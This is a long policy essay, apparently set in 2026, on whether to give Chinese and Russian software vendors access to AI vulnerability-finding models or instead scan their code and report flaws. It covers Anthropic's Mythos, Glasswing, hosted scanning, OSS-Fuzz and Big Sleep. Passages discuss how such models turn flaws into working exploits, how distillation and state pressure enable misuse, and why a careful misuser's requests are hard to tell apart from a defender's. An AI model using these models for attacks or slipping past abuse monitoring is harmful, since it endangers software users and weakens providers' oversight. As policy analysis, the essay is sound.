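# Scanning rival-state software and notifying its vendors, compared with sharing AI tools

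## Why rival-state vendors pose a problem for AI flaw-finding

AI models can now find security flaws in software faster than people can fix them. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was especially good at this, and offered it to a limited group of companies and foundations so that they could fix their own products before attackers struck. That group mostly excludes companies in China and Russia, which the US government treats as strategic rivals, but people around the world use software from both countries. Hikvision, a company in Hangzhou, sells surveillance cameras worldwide, and Igor Pavlov, a Russian programmer, maintains the popular file compression tool 7-Zip. A security flaw in either product endangers users abroad as much as users at home. Giving such vendors the model would help them fix their products, but it would also give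 them a powerful means of attack. Someone else could instead scan their software and tell them privately about the flaws.

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading a private file or taking over the machine. The company that makes and repairs a product is its vendor. Much software has no vendor, only a maintainer, often a volunteer, who looks after it. This is common with open-source software, whose human-readable source code anyone may read and copy. Vendors of closed-source software keep that code private and ship only the form that machines run, which is much harder for outsiders to study.

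A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the text that launched the April programme, defines the term slightly differently, as a flaw previously unknown to the software's developers. The difference hardly matters to users, who are just as exposed when the vendor knows about a flaw but hasn't repaired it.

### From discovery to repair

Security researchers have a routine, called coordinated disclosure, for handling flaws in other people's software. The finder tells the vendor privately and publishes only after a fix exists or a deadline has passed.

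Vulnerability disclosure begins when someone finds a suspected flaw by reading the code, feeding the program malformed input until it fails, or using an AI model. Someone then has to confirm the flaw, a step called triage, because many suspected flaws are false alarms, trivial, or already known to the vendor. The finder then reports it privately to the vendor or maintainer. If the finder has no contact there or gets no answer, a coordinator, such as a national computer emergency response team, can pass the report on. The vendor then writes, tests and releases a fix, and the details become public so that users understand why they should update. Users remain vulnerable until they install the fix, and they are often slow to update devices such as warehouse security cameras.

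One of the first flaws that Mythos Preview found went through this routine smoothly. It had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security that runs firewalls and other critical equipment, for 27 years. An attacker could crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw, the maintainers patched it, and the public description came afterwards. For many flaws that still had no fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the text of the details. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but Anthropic can use it to prove later that it had the finding on the day it published the hash.

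OpenBSD is an easy case because its code is public and its maintainers answer their mail. A Chinese router company could be harder to work with at almost every step if its code is private, it has no working address for security reports, and it has some reason to distrust an American sender.

### Chosen defenders first

Many software flaws used to go unnoticed for years because only a few experts could find them. Anthropic argued in April that AI models had sharply cut the cost and expertise needed. Its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One was in FFmpeg, a component many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long to people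 with fewer scruples, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

The result was Project Glasswing. On 7 April Anthropic named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and six other launch partners. It also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. By 2 June the first partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved the members into a wider programme with three tiers of access, for which security teams apply.

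A large Chinese maker of phones or routers would easily pass the 100-million test, but an older rule about ownership excludes it. In September 2025, Anthropic blocked its services to any company majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, including the company's overseas operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Anthropic also prohibits use of its products from within China, which a spokesperson repeated in June 2026, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Both rules apply regardless of how important a vendor's software is to the rest of the world.

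Making an exception for vendors who only want to repair their own products is risky because the same work can produce attacks. To show that a suspected flaw is real, a tester usually writes a small program that triggers it, and that program often needs little more work to become an attack. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. A vendor with the model can use much the same steps to look for flaws in its own router or in a foreign ministry's mail server.

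In June Anthropic conceded that it lacked safeguards strong and precise enough to stop this sort of misuse, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. By October it was using automatic filters, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests, and was offering vetted professionals a version that blocked less. The safety of that version depends largely on the vetting, and an American company has trouble vetting a firm that answers to the Chinese government.

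### The request in Singapore

Official US–China talks on AI safety had largely stalled by the spring of 2026, but think tanks, experts and companies kept meeting, as a participant recounts in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. These unofficial meetings, which diplomats call Track 2, often help prepare for formal talks. At one closed-door session in Singapore that spring, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they refused.

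The New York Times first reported the request. Telecom Live's summary, *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, says that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, hosted the meeting, and that White House National Security Council officials were alarmed to hear of the exchange. US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, which is a plausible inference on their part. The request was for the model itself, which is much more to ask for than a list of flaws in Chinese products.

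Anthropic had publicly given its reasons for such a refusal before the meeting. When it tightened its ownership rule in 2025, it argued that foreign subsidiaries could be used to gain access to its technology and advance military applications. The Glasswing announcement lists China, Iran, North Korea and Russia among the sources of state-sponsored attacks on infrastructure and calls for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. The US government shared the worry. It limited exports of Mythos in June partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

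*China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Business Times in early August, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that officials in Beijing feared someone would use Mythos as a weapon against China and asked why Anthropic was denying the country access for normal purposes. On 30 August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster that often signals official thinking, publicly accused Anthropic of bad behaviour in a post described in Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account demanded proof that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any substantive talks. It also called for both sides to draw a line together between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition".

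That demand is self-serving, but it points to a real weakness in the American position. The fear that a Chinese company would use Mythos to attack American networks is a good reason to withhold Mythos, but a poor reason to withhold a report about a flaw in that company's own router, which American households may also use. The wish to stay ahead in AI is likewise a reason not to share the model, but it has little bearing on reports of flaws.

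Chinese critics also object on commercial grounds. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China, who wrote that Glasswing leaves Chinese vendors "completely excluded". Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals depend on open-source programs and general-purpose operating systems in which Mythos has found many serious flaws. The analysts argued that Glasswing partners can learn of these flaws and repair them quickly, while Chinese vendors lack both the information and the guidance on fixes, so their systems stay open to attack for longer.

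Once the maintainers of an open-source project release a fix, a bank in Shanghai can install it on the same day as a bank in Frankfurt. Partners may still get a head start by sharing what they learn among themselves. The more serious gap is in the closed code that Chinese vendors write and sell, where a fix made elsewhere does not help.

Beijing's own conduct weakens its protest. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that in July it was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models and discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Chinese companies can also find flaws without Mythos. The security firm 360 says its own AI agent has found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, some of them in Microsoft Office, according to Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI,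 Echoing Mythos* (2026). The count comes from 360 itself and does not show how many of the flaws were dangerous. If the claim is even roughly true, a refusal from Anthropic harms Chinese vendors less than IDC's analysts fear and protects the United States less than it appears to. Anthropic itself expected in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

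### Three routes and how to judge them

There are three ways to use a strong model to find flaws in a rival-state vendor's software. Under model access, the vendor queries the model and directs its work, as Glasswing partners do. Under hosted scanning, the vendor submits its own code to a service and gets findings back, but cannot use the model for anything else. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests patches, is similar, though Anthropic built it on its publicly available models. Under outside scanning, an AI developer or another third party looks for flaws without the vendor's involvement and reports what it finds through coordinated disclosure.

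Outsiders already scan open-source software on a large scale. Anthropic has run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to its *Glasswing initial update*. Outside security firms help triage the results before a report goes to the maintainers. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects as of 2 November.

Nobody appears to have published a developed policy proposal to do the same for rival-state vendors. The closest is ChinaTalk's *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, which argues that models of this class could let Americans review foreign-made devices, such as the battery management systems in data centres, one producer at a time instead of banning every Chinese product. That proposal is about what to buy, so a reviewer could reject a bad device without telling its maker why. Anthropic has suggested that an independent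 body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but has not said whether that body should serve vendors in China or Russia. Any comparison of the three routes therefore has to draw on programmes built for other purposes.

The first of four measures for comparing the routes is how much of a vendor's software a scan can examine. A vendor has all of its own source code, while an outsider may have only the open-source part and whatever it can learn from a purchased device. An outsider may also need permission. The policy in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* covers closed-source software only where Anthropic is authorised to do the research.

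The number of flaws fixed is a harder test than the number found. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching, and even accurate reports protect no one if nobody reads them. A vendor that asked for a scan has at least shown some interest in the results, but one that receives an unexpected report from a rival country may suspect a trick or have no staff to deal with it.

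Exposure is the number of parties who know of an unfixed flaw and how long they know of it before users are safe. A vendor that scans its own code with its own copy of a model may be the only party that knows. If the vendor uses a model or hosted scanning through an American service, the service's operator can see the work too. Outside scanning adds the finder and perhaps a triage firm and a coordinator. Any of these parties' governments may want to learn of the flaw first.

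The last measure is misuse of the tool, meaning the harm that the vendor, or anyone who can command it or steal from it, could do with the model. Model access carries the most risk. Hosted scanning reduces the risk, but a dishonest vendor could still submit someone else's code as its own. Outside scanning gives the vendor only knowledge of flaws in a product it already controls, though customers who have not yet installed the fix have to trust the vendor with that knowledge.

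## What a vendor gains from the model, and what else it can do with it

A vendor with the model can use it to examine source code that nobody outside the company has read. The fullest public account of a vendor using AI models on its own code is Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), which describes how Mozilla used Anthropic's models on its Firefox browser. Firefox is open-source, so whatever advantage Mozilla had over outsiders came from something other than secrecy. A router company that keeps its code private should have a bigger advantage.

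### Finding and fixing flaws from the inside

Mozilla had tried AI code audits for a few years before 2026. The older models only read the code, and they raised so many false alarms that engineers couldn't use them at scale. Better models helped, and so did harnesses, which are programs that give a model instructions and tools and let it run experiments to check its guesses. Mozilla built one on top of its existing system for fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail. Engineers watched the first runs in a terminal and adjusted the prompts. Once those runs went well, the engineers ran many copies of the model in parallel, each looking for flaws in a single file.

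An outsider could build a similar harness, and Anthropic now gives one to qualifying customers. But Mozilla found that every step around the harness, from spotting duplicates to shipping fixes, had to fit its own code and working habits. The people building the system worked closely with the engineers who received its reports and changed it many times in response to their feedback, which outsiders rarely get.

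Testing is also easier for the vendor. When the model finds a possible flaw, it writes a test case and runs it on a copy of Firefox that engineers have set up to detect memory errors. Some of the most serious flaws let an attacker break out of the sandbox, the walled-off process in which a browser runs web pages. To look for these, the model may rewrite the part of Firefox inside the sandbox to behave as if an attacker had already taken it over. A vendor can rebuild its product for tests like these at any time, which someone who bought a router in a shop usually can't do.

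Outsiders also lack context. Anthropic acknowledges that when it looks for flaws in other people's software, it may report a false alarm because it missed something about the code. A vendor's engineers know which parts of a product an attacker can reach and which risks the company has already accepted.

Vendors also need less convincing about flaws they find themselves. Mozilla rates most flaws by how the program crashes and generally doesn't build a working attack to see whether one is possible. It assumes that a patient enough attacker could exploit any of the serious ones, and spends the time finding and fixing more. An outside reporter has to persuade engineers who don't know them. Firefox's engineers told Anthropic that they trusted its reports because each came with a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration and a proposed patch.

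A model can draft the patch, but someone has to check that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. Anthropic does this with automated tools that try to trigger the original flaw again and then run the product's ordinary tests. It expects maintainers to know best how to build such tools for their own code, and a vendor of closed-source software may be the only one that has those tests.

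The last step is to scan again before each release. Mozilla plans to scan every change as it enters the code, to catch some new flaws before they reach users. An outsider can do the same for an open-source project, but can scan a closed-source product only once it is on sale, when any new flaws have already shipped. Repeated scans are useful even when the code hasn't changed, because two AI scans of the same code can find different flaws.

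A vendor that runs the model itself can also see which attacks fail, a smaller benefit that a bug report can't provide. Mozilla's engineers saw in their logs that the model had repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a method that an earlier redesign had blocked, and so learned that the redesign had been worthwhile.

All of this takes people. More than 100 contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others built the system, sorted the findings and managed the releases. A large Chinese phone maker could probably match that, but Igor Pavlov, who maintains 7-Zip, could not. If a model found 200 flaws in his software in a week, the main result might be a backlog.

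### What the results show

The Glasswing partners are the largest group of organisations to have used the model on their own code. According to Anthropic, after one month most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, and together they had found more than 10,000. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

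These are counts of flaws found, and Anthropic gave no matching total for flaws fixed. The severity ratings may also be too high. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source projects that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. If the partners' total uses the model's own ratings, the true number of serious flaws could be nearer 6,000, which is still a lot for one month.

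In the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta, customers used the hosted scanning service to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The scanning was done by Claude Opus 4.7, which is publicly available. Over a somewhat longer period, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2,100 may include minor flaws and many maintainers had received their reports only recently. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually wait on volunteers. That favors both model access and hosted scanning, since both give findings directly to people who can act on them.

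Firefox is the closest thing to a direct comparison, because Anthropic searched it from outside before Mozilla searched it from inside. Anthropic's researchers spent two weeks searching it with Claude Opus 4.6. The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes, and by the time the researchers had confirmed and submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked them to send everything in bulk without checking each item. They submitted 112 reports. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, compared handling them to an incident response, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

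| | Fixed in Firefox 148 | Fixed in Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Who searched | Anthropic, from outside | Mozilla, from inside |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high severity | 14 | 180 |

Mozilla's position inside the project does not explain the whole difference, because the model and the harness also changed. Mozilla had first run its own harness with Opus 4.6 and found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws, but it published no separate count that would show how much each change contributed. Its monthly totals suggest that the model mattered a lot. Firefox shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, when Firefox 150 came out. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's statement that the 271 flaws came from an initial evaluation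 of an early version of the model.

The outside search was also productive. Using a weaker model, Anthropic found 14 high-severity flaws in two weeks, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. But Mozilla wanted the reports and had the staff to deal with them, so it was about the best recipient an outsider could hope for.

### The same skill pointed outward

A vendor can run nearly all of these steps on software it doesn't own, as long as it can get the code, which takes a few minutes for open-source software.

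In early 2026, AI models were still much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write attacks using the flaws it had reported to Mozilla. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two attacks that worked, and only in a test setup with some of the browser's protections removed. Anthropic warned at the time that this gap was unlikely to last very long, and Mythos Preview soon confirmed this by producing 181 Firefox attacks.

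Anthropic can watch for misuse because it keeps the prompts and outputs of Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had an agreement to store nothing. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that it does this because some abuse, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign, can be detected only across many requests. This should catch careless users, but careful ones are harder to catch because a team testing its own router sends much the same requests as a team preparing to attack that router in somebody else's building. If Anthropic closes an account, the user still has every flaw it has already found.

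Even an honest vendor can be a risk, because a government can pressure a company within its borders to lend out its account or run a few searches, apart from any duty to report flaws to the state. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security firm 360 and a member of China's top political advisory body, has called flaw-finding AI a national strategic asset that can defend infrastructure and also give an offensive advantage, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Zhou was talking about Chinese tools, but Beijing would probably value an American one at least as much.

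Vendors could also use the model to train a competing model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it picks up some of the same abilities. A vendor that spends months repairing its own code will accumulate thousands of worked examples of how to find, prove and fix a flaw, and these are excellent training material for a Chinese model meant to do the same. In *Beyond Glasswing*, the security researchers Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) call distillation by adversaries "profoundly difficult to stop".

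When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos model with extra safeguards, it tried to stop distillation by passing suspected attempts to a weaker model without telling users. Researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologised and began telling users when it rerouted their requests, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

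### Hosted scanning as the middle route

Anthropic started testing its hosted scanner with a small group of customers in February 2026. On 21 August it switched the service, by then called Claude Security, to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to the model and can try to steer it towards harm. Someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less opportunity to do that. Anthropic is building Mythos 5 into other companies' security products on the same principle, and OpenAI also vets security teams before giving them its strongest tools, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes.

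A customer connects up to eight code repositories to the service. The model reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes who might attack the product and how. The customer can correct this description. The model scans all the code once and then scans changes as they arrive. It tries to disprove each finding before the customer sees it. Each surviving finding includes the flaw's location, a severity rating, an explanation of how an attacker would exploit the flaw, and a suggested repair. Customers can chat about their project, but only with a model their organisation already has access to, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*.

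If Hikvision could buy this service, which Anthropic's ownership rule currently prevents, it could not use Mythos to write a finished attack or break into a live network. A government that took over Hikvision's account would get a list of flaws in Hikvision's cameras, which would be bad for camera owners but much less powerful than a general hacking tool. Distillation would also be harder because the customer sees the finished findings and little of the work behind them, though the findings would still have some value as training examples.

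False claims of ownership remain a problem. CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out embedded security scanning for Claude* reported that testers in February had to agree to scan only code that their company owned and had the right to scan. Customers still accept much the same condition, but the published instructions don't ask for proof. Anthropic could easily recognise a famous open-source project that someone had uploaded as their own, but it would have more trouble recognising private code that a customer had stolen from a competitor.

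An honest customer can cause a similar problem. The terms let customers scan open-source code in their own codebase, and routers and cameras usually contain a lot of it. A Chinese router maker could therefore learn of an unknown flaw in a component that American routers also use, even by scanning only its own product. Hosted scanning for rival-state vendors would need a rule for this case. The obvious one is that the operator reports flaws in shared components to their maintainers at the same time as it tells the customer. The customer would have to agree to this beforehand, because it would disclose some findings from a private scan.

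A vendor's main objection is that it has to send its source code outside the company. Claude Security doesn't offer zero data retention or support encryption keys that the customer controls, and Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it to. By default, no Anthropic employee can read stored conversations, and a tamper-proof log records any access by the few approved reviewers. These controls probably wouldn't reassure a cautious Chinese vendor, which would worry less about Anthropic's staff than about what an American court or agency might order. The service also keeps a record of each flaw until the customer fixes it, and a foreign intelligence agency would find that list more useful than the code.

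Zhou argued in June that China faced "one-way transparency" if American organisations could scan software and critical systems with Mythos-like models while Chinese companies had nothing similar. Hosted scanning would fix some of the software flaws behind that worry, but the vendor would first have to make itself more transparent to an American company.

Dependence on the model is another reason to refuse it. On 12 June the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not easily comply in any other way. A vendor that had made a Mythos scan part of its release process would have had to ship without the scan or delay the release. European customers had reason to be annoyed, but a Chinese company would have to assume that it could happen again, and that the next order might target China in particular.

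Technical measures could ease some of these fears. A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, can shield code from the people who run the machine. But hiding the vendor's code from the operator also makes it harder for the operator to notice if the vendor submits somebody else's code. Anthropic offers a separate scanning plugin for customers who insist that it store nothing, but the plugin works only with the models those customers already have. Mythos-class models come with 30 days' storage, so a vendor that insists on no storage can't use the strongest model.

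### The dispute over restriction

Ee and Kraprayoon worked on the case for restriction at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, before Glasswing existed. In a 2025 report, they and their colleagues coined the term "differential access" for shaping who gets powerful cyber tools so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer might promote weaker tools to everyone or, at the strictest, deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few. It can still help those it refuses, for instance by telling companies about flaws its model has found in their products. This is very close to outside scanning, though the report did not propose it for rival states.

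The argument depends on giving defenders a head start, which is also what Anthropic wanted from Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricting access delays useful products, makes a developer's claims harder to check and divides the world into AI haves and have-nots. They also think the head start is worth little unless someone decides which defenders need help most and supplies them with working tools and trained staff. In June they estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about eight months behind the best models overall.

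The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, thinks the restriction does more harm than good. It argues that tiers leave most defenders unprotected while they wait to be selected, and that large companies benefit because they can afford lawyers and lobbyists. Its best example is a bank and an attacker with the same model, where the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and the attacker can't. On this view, everyone should have the model because defenders will gain more from it than attackers will.

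R Street also cites a test by the security start-up Aisle, in which all eight of the cheap open models tested detected a flaw that was widely reported when Mythos found it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Aisle ran the models on the relevant code, and much of the difficulty is in finding which part of a huge program to examine. The bank example is reasonable, but it assumes that the bank can repair flaws as quickly as it finds them. It also applies less well to open-source software, which the attacker can scan too.

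The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, worries more about concentrated power. It argues that restrictions give a few companies and government agencies control of AI, and draw money and attention away from better patching and sturdier systems. It cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which handles much of America's civilian cyber defence. It also warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI if they see Washington cut off access at will. Yet it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

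The two sides disagree less than it seems. Both expect the restrictions to lose their effect within months, and both want more help for hospitals, utilities and other organisations that Glasswing left out. Hosted scanning has since addressed part of R Street's complaint, because any company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can now have Mythos scan its code.

Neither side says much about defenders that may also be attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon want the effort extended abroad, but only to allies. R Street's example is an American bank, which nobody expects to break into a foreign ministry's networks. Hikvision would also benefit from scanning its own code, but someone there might use the model for attacks as well. R Street's argument is therefore a reason to get Hikvision's code scanned, but it doesn't show that Hikvision should run the model itself.

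### Refusal when China has its own tools

Chinese companies are already building their own flaw-finding systems. In June, the Chinese company 360 unveiled Tulongfeng, which Zhou called "China's version of Mythos". The company claimed that it had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The share may be low because checking is slow everywhere, but 105 is the more reliable figure.

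Zhou conceded that Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind in basic capability, but said his company matches Mythos by combining a model with security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. Mozilla's experience partly supports this. Much of its progress came from the system it built around the model, and once that system existed, swapping in a different model was trivial. But Mozilla also found that a better model improved every part of the system at once, from finding flaws to demonstrating them. A good system around the model can narrow the gap Zhou described, but he has not shown that it closes it.

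The Chinese company Zhipu released a newer system, GLM-5.3, in August and said it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. It also beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of how well AI handles real security flaws, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. The comparison with Fable 5 may overstate GLM-5.3's ability, because Anthropic designed Fable to hold back on this kind of work. Still, a Chinese vendor that wants an AI model to search its code now has at least two domestic suppliers.

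Chinese companies can therefore now find flaws with AI even if Anthropic refuses them its model, but refusal can keep them some months behind the best American models. Each stronger model Anthropic releases renews that delay. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate it at eight months, so the lead that Mythos Preview opened in April would be ending about now, but Anthropic has already replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5. Refusal also denies Chinese developers high-quality outputs to train on, which would help them shorten the delay. These benefits are probably enough to justify withholding the model itself.

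Withholding the strongest American models from Chinese vendors leaves some flaws in their products for longer, because Tulongfeng and GLM-5.3 can't yet find everything those models can. Anyone who already has a stronger model can look for these flaws without giving the model to the vendor, as long as they can get access to the code.

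## How outside scanning finds and checks flaws in open-source code

Open-source code is the easiest software to scan from outside, because anyone can download it. Google has tested other people's open-source projects for free since December 2016, and Anthropic started a similar service in October 2026. Both follow much the same steps. Someone chooses a project and builds its code into a running program. A machine searches for possible flaws and tries to reproduce each one. A person or another machine then removes the duplicates, rates how dangerous the rest are, drafts a fix and writes a report for the maintainer.

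Automated tools have become very good at the early steps of finding and checking flaws. The later steps depend on knowing what matters to a particular project, and a finder who has never spoken to its maintainers often misjudges this.

### Fuzzing on Google's machines

Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes the projects that join it. To join, maintainers send a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) to the public OSS-Fuzz repository. The request adds a folder with a few files that Google's machines use to build the project. Google prioritizes software that much of the world's computing depends on.

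The project also needs a fuzz target, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the part of the program under test. In an image library, for instance, the target would treat the bytes as a picture and try to open it. Backhouse (2021) helped write one for Exiv2, a library that reads the information stored in photo files. The target found numerous bugs but needed some more adjustment before it worked with OSS-Fuzz.

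Google's machines then build the project with extra checks that stop the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. The fuzzer starts from sample inputs, changes them at random, and keeps any that reach code the earlier inputs didn't. When an input crashes the program, the service saves it, trims it to the part that causes the crash, and groups the crash with others that happened in the same place in the code. The maintainers automatically get a private notice and have 90 days before the details become public, according to *OSS-Fuzz Automates Fuzzing to Secure Core Open Source*, a summary of Google's launch announcement. Since the saved input causes the crash every time, it proves the bug exists, and the service can run it again to check whether a fix worked.

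After five months, 47 projects had joined OSS-Fuzz and Google was running 10 trillion test inputs a day. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service had found more than 1,000 bugs by then, including 264 potential vulnerabilities. The rest were ordinary bugs, which make a program misbehave without giving an attacker anything useful. By May 2025 the service had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*, which summarises the service's own page.

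Google has since used a language model to write fuzz targets and work out what caused each crash, an effort that covered 272 projects and found 26 flaws, according to SC Media. It also attaches draft patches from CodeMender, an AI repair tool, to some reports. According to Google's *From finding to fixing*, these patches are limited to memory errors in C and C++ projects, and maintainers can opt out.

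Fuzzing has two weaknesses that better automation doesn't fully fix. It tests only the code that some fuzz target reaches, and it mostly detects mistakes that crash the program, so it can miss a flaw like a login page that accepts any password. It can also miss a memory error that requires an unlikely combination of inputs, as it did for years with the one in FFmpeg.

### What Big Sleep adds

Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google DeepMind built with Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, imitates human researchers, who usually start by reading the code and asking what its author forgot. The agent reads source code, guesses where a mistake might be, and tries to reproduce it.

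Google announced the first success of its AI agent, Big Sleep, in November 2024. The agent had found a stack buffer underflow in SQLite, the most widely used open-source database engine. In this type of flaw, a program accesses memory just before a temporary storage area. Google believed the discovery was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software, according to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*.

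The second SQLite flaw, in July 2025, was more urgent. Google's threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a flaw it could not identify. It passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw, a spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). Without the agent, someone would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand while the attackers prepared, according to Google Cloud. Walker (2025) wrote in *A summer of security* that Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attack in this way.

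Google didn't reveal the clues or name the attackers, so it is hard to judge how much Big Sleep contributed. But the case shows that a large outside finder can have information that a volunteer maintaining a database library lacks, because Google watches attackers across the internet.

Big Sleep's published totals are small. In August 2025, Google published 20 flaws in software including a multimedia framework and the database Redis, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. The agent found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and a person checked it before Google reported it, according to Çelebi (2025), *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*. The latest public count appears to be "more than 25", which BTW Media gave in November 2025. That figure is a year old and probably leaves out many flaws. Google also uses Big Sleep on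 its own products, including the Chrome browser, according to Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*.

### Anthropic's OSS Scanner

Anthropic opened its service, OSS Scanner, on 8 October 2026. Anthropic modelled it on Google's OSS-Fuzz but uses its own strongest language models, including Claude Mythos, to search for flaws. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), it also borrowed Google's admission criteria. Projects should be well established and important to infrastructure or users' security, and it helps if they handle data from strangers or if many other projects depend on them.

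A project's core maintainers apply with a pull request, and Anthropic checks by hand that they are who they claim to be. They have to supply the address of the code, a contact, and a Dockerfile, a script that installs whatever the project needs and builds it (Cornelißen, 2026, *OSS Scanner*). The scan then runs without internet access. Maintainers can also tell Anthropic which parts to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how they rate severity, and what sort of patches they prefer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). This gives the scanner some of the context that a vendor's own engineers would have.

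AI agents cross-check the findings, and a bundle of reports goes to the maintainers by email without a human at Anthropic reading them first. Each report explains the suspected flaw and includes a reproducer, a file or small program that triggers it. Where possible, the model adds a patch and identifies the change that introduced the flaw. Later scans look for new flaws and for old ones that earlier scans missed.

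These reports have no deadline, unlike those from OSS-Fuzz. If Anthropic later confirms a finding by hand, it may set a 90-day deadline that starts when it tells the maintainers. It would be unfair to hold volunteers to a deadline for a flaw that might not be real. But as Cornelißen points out, without a deadline a real flaw can get lost in a pile of reports, with nobody to ask about it.

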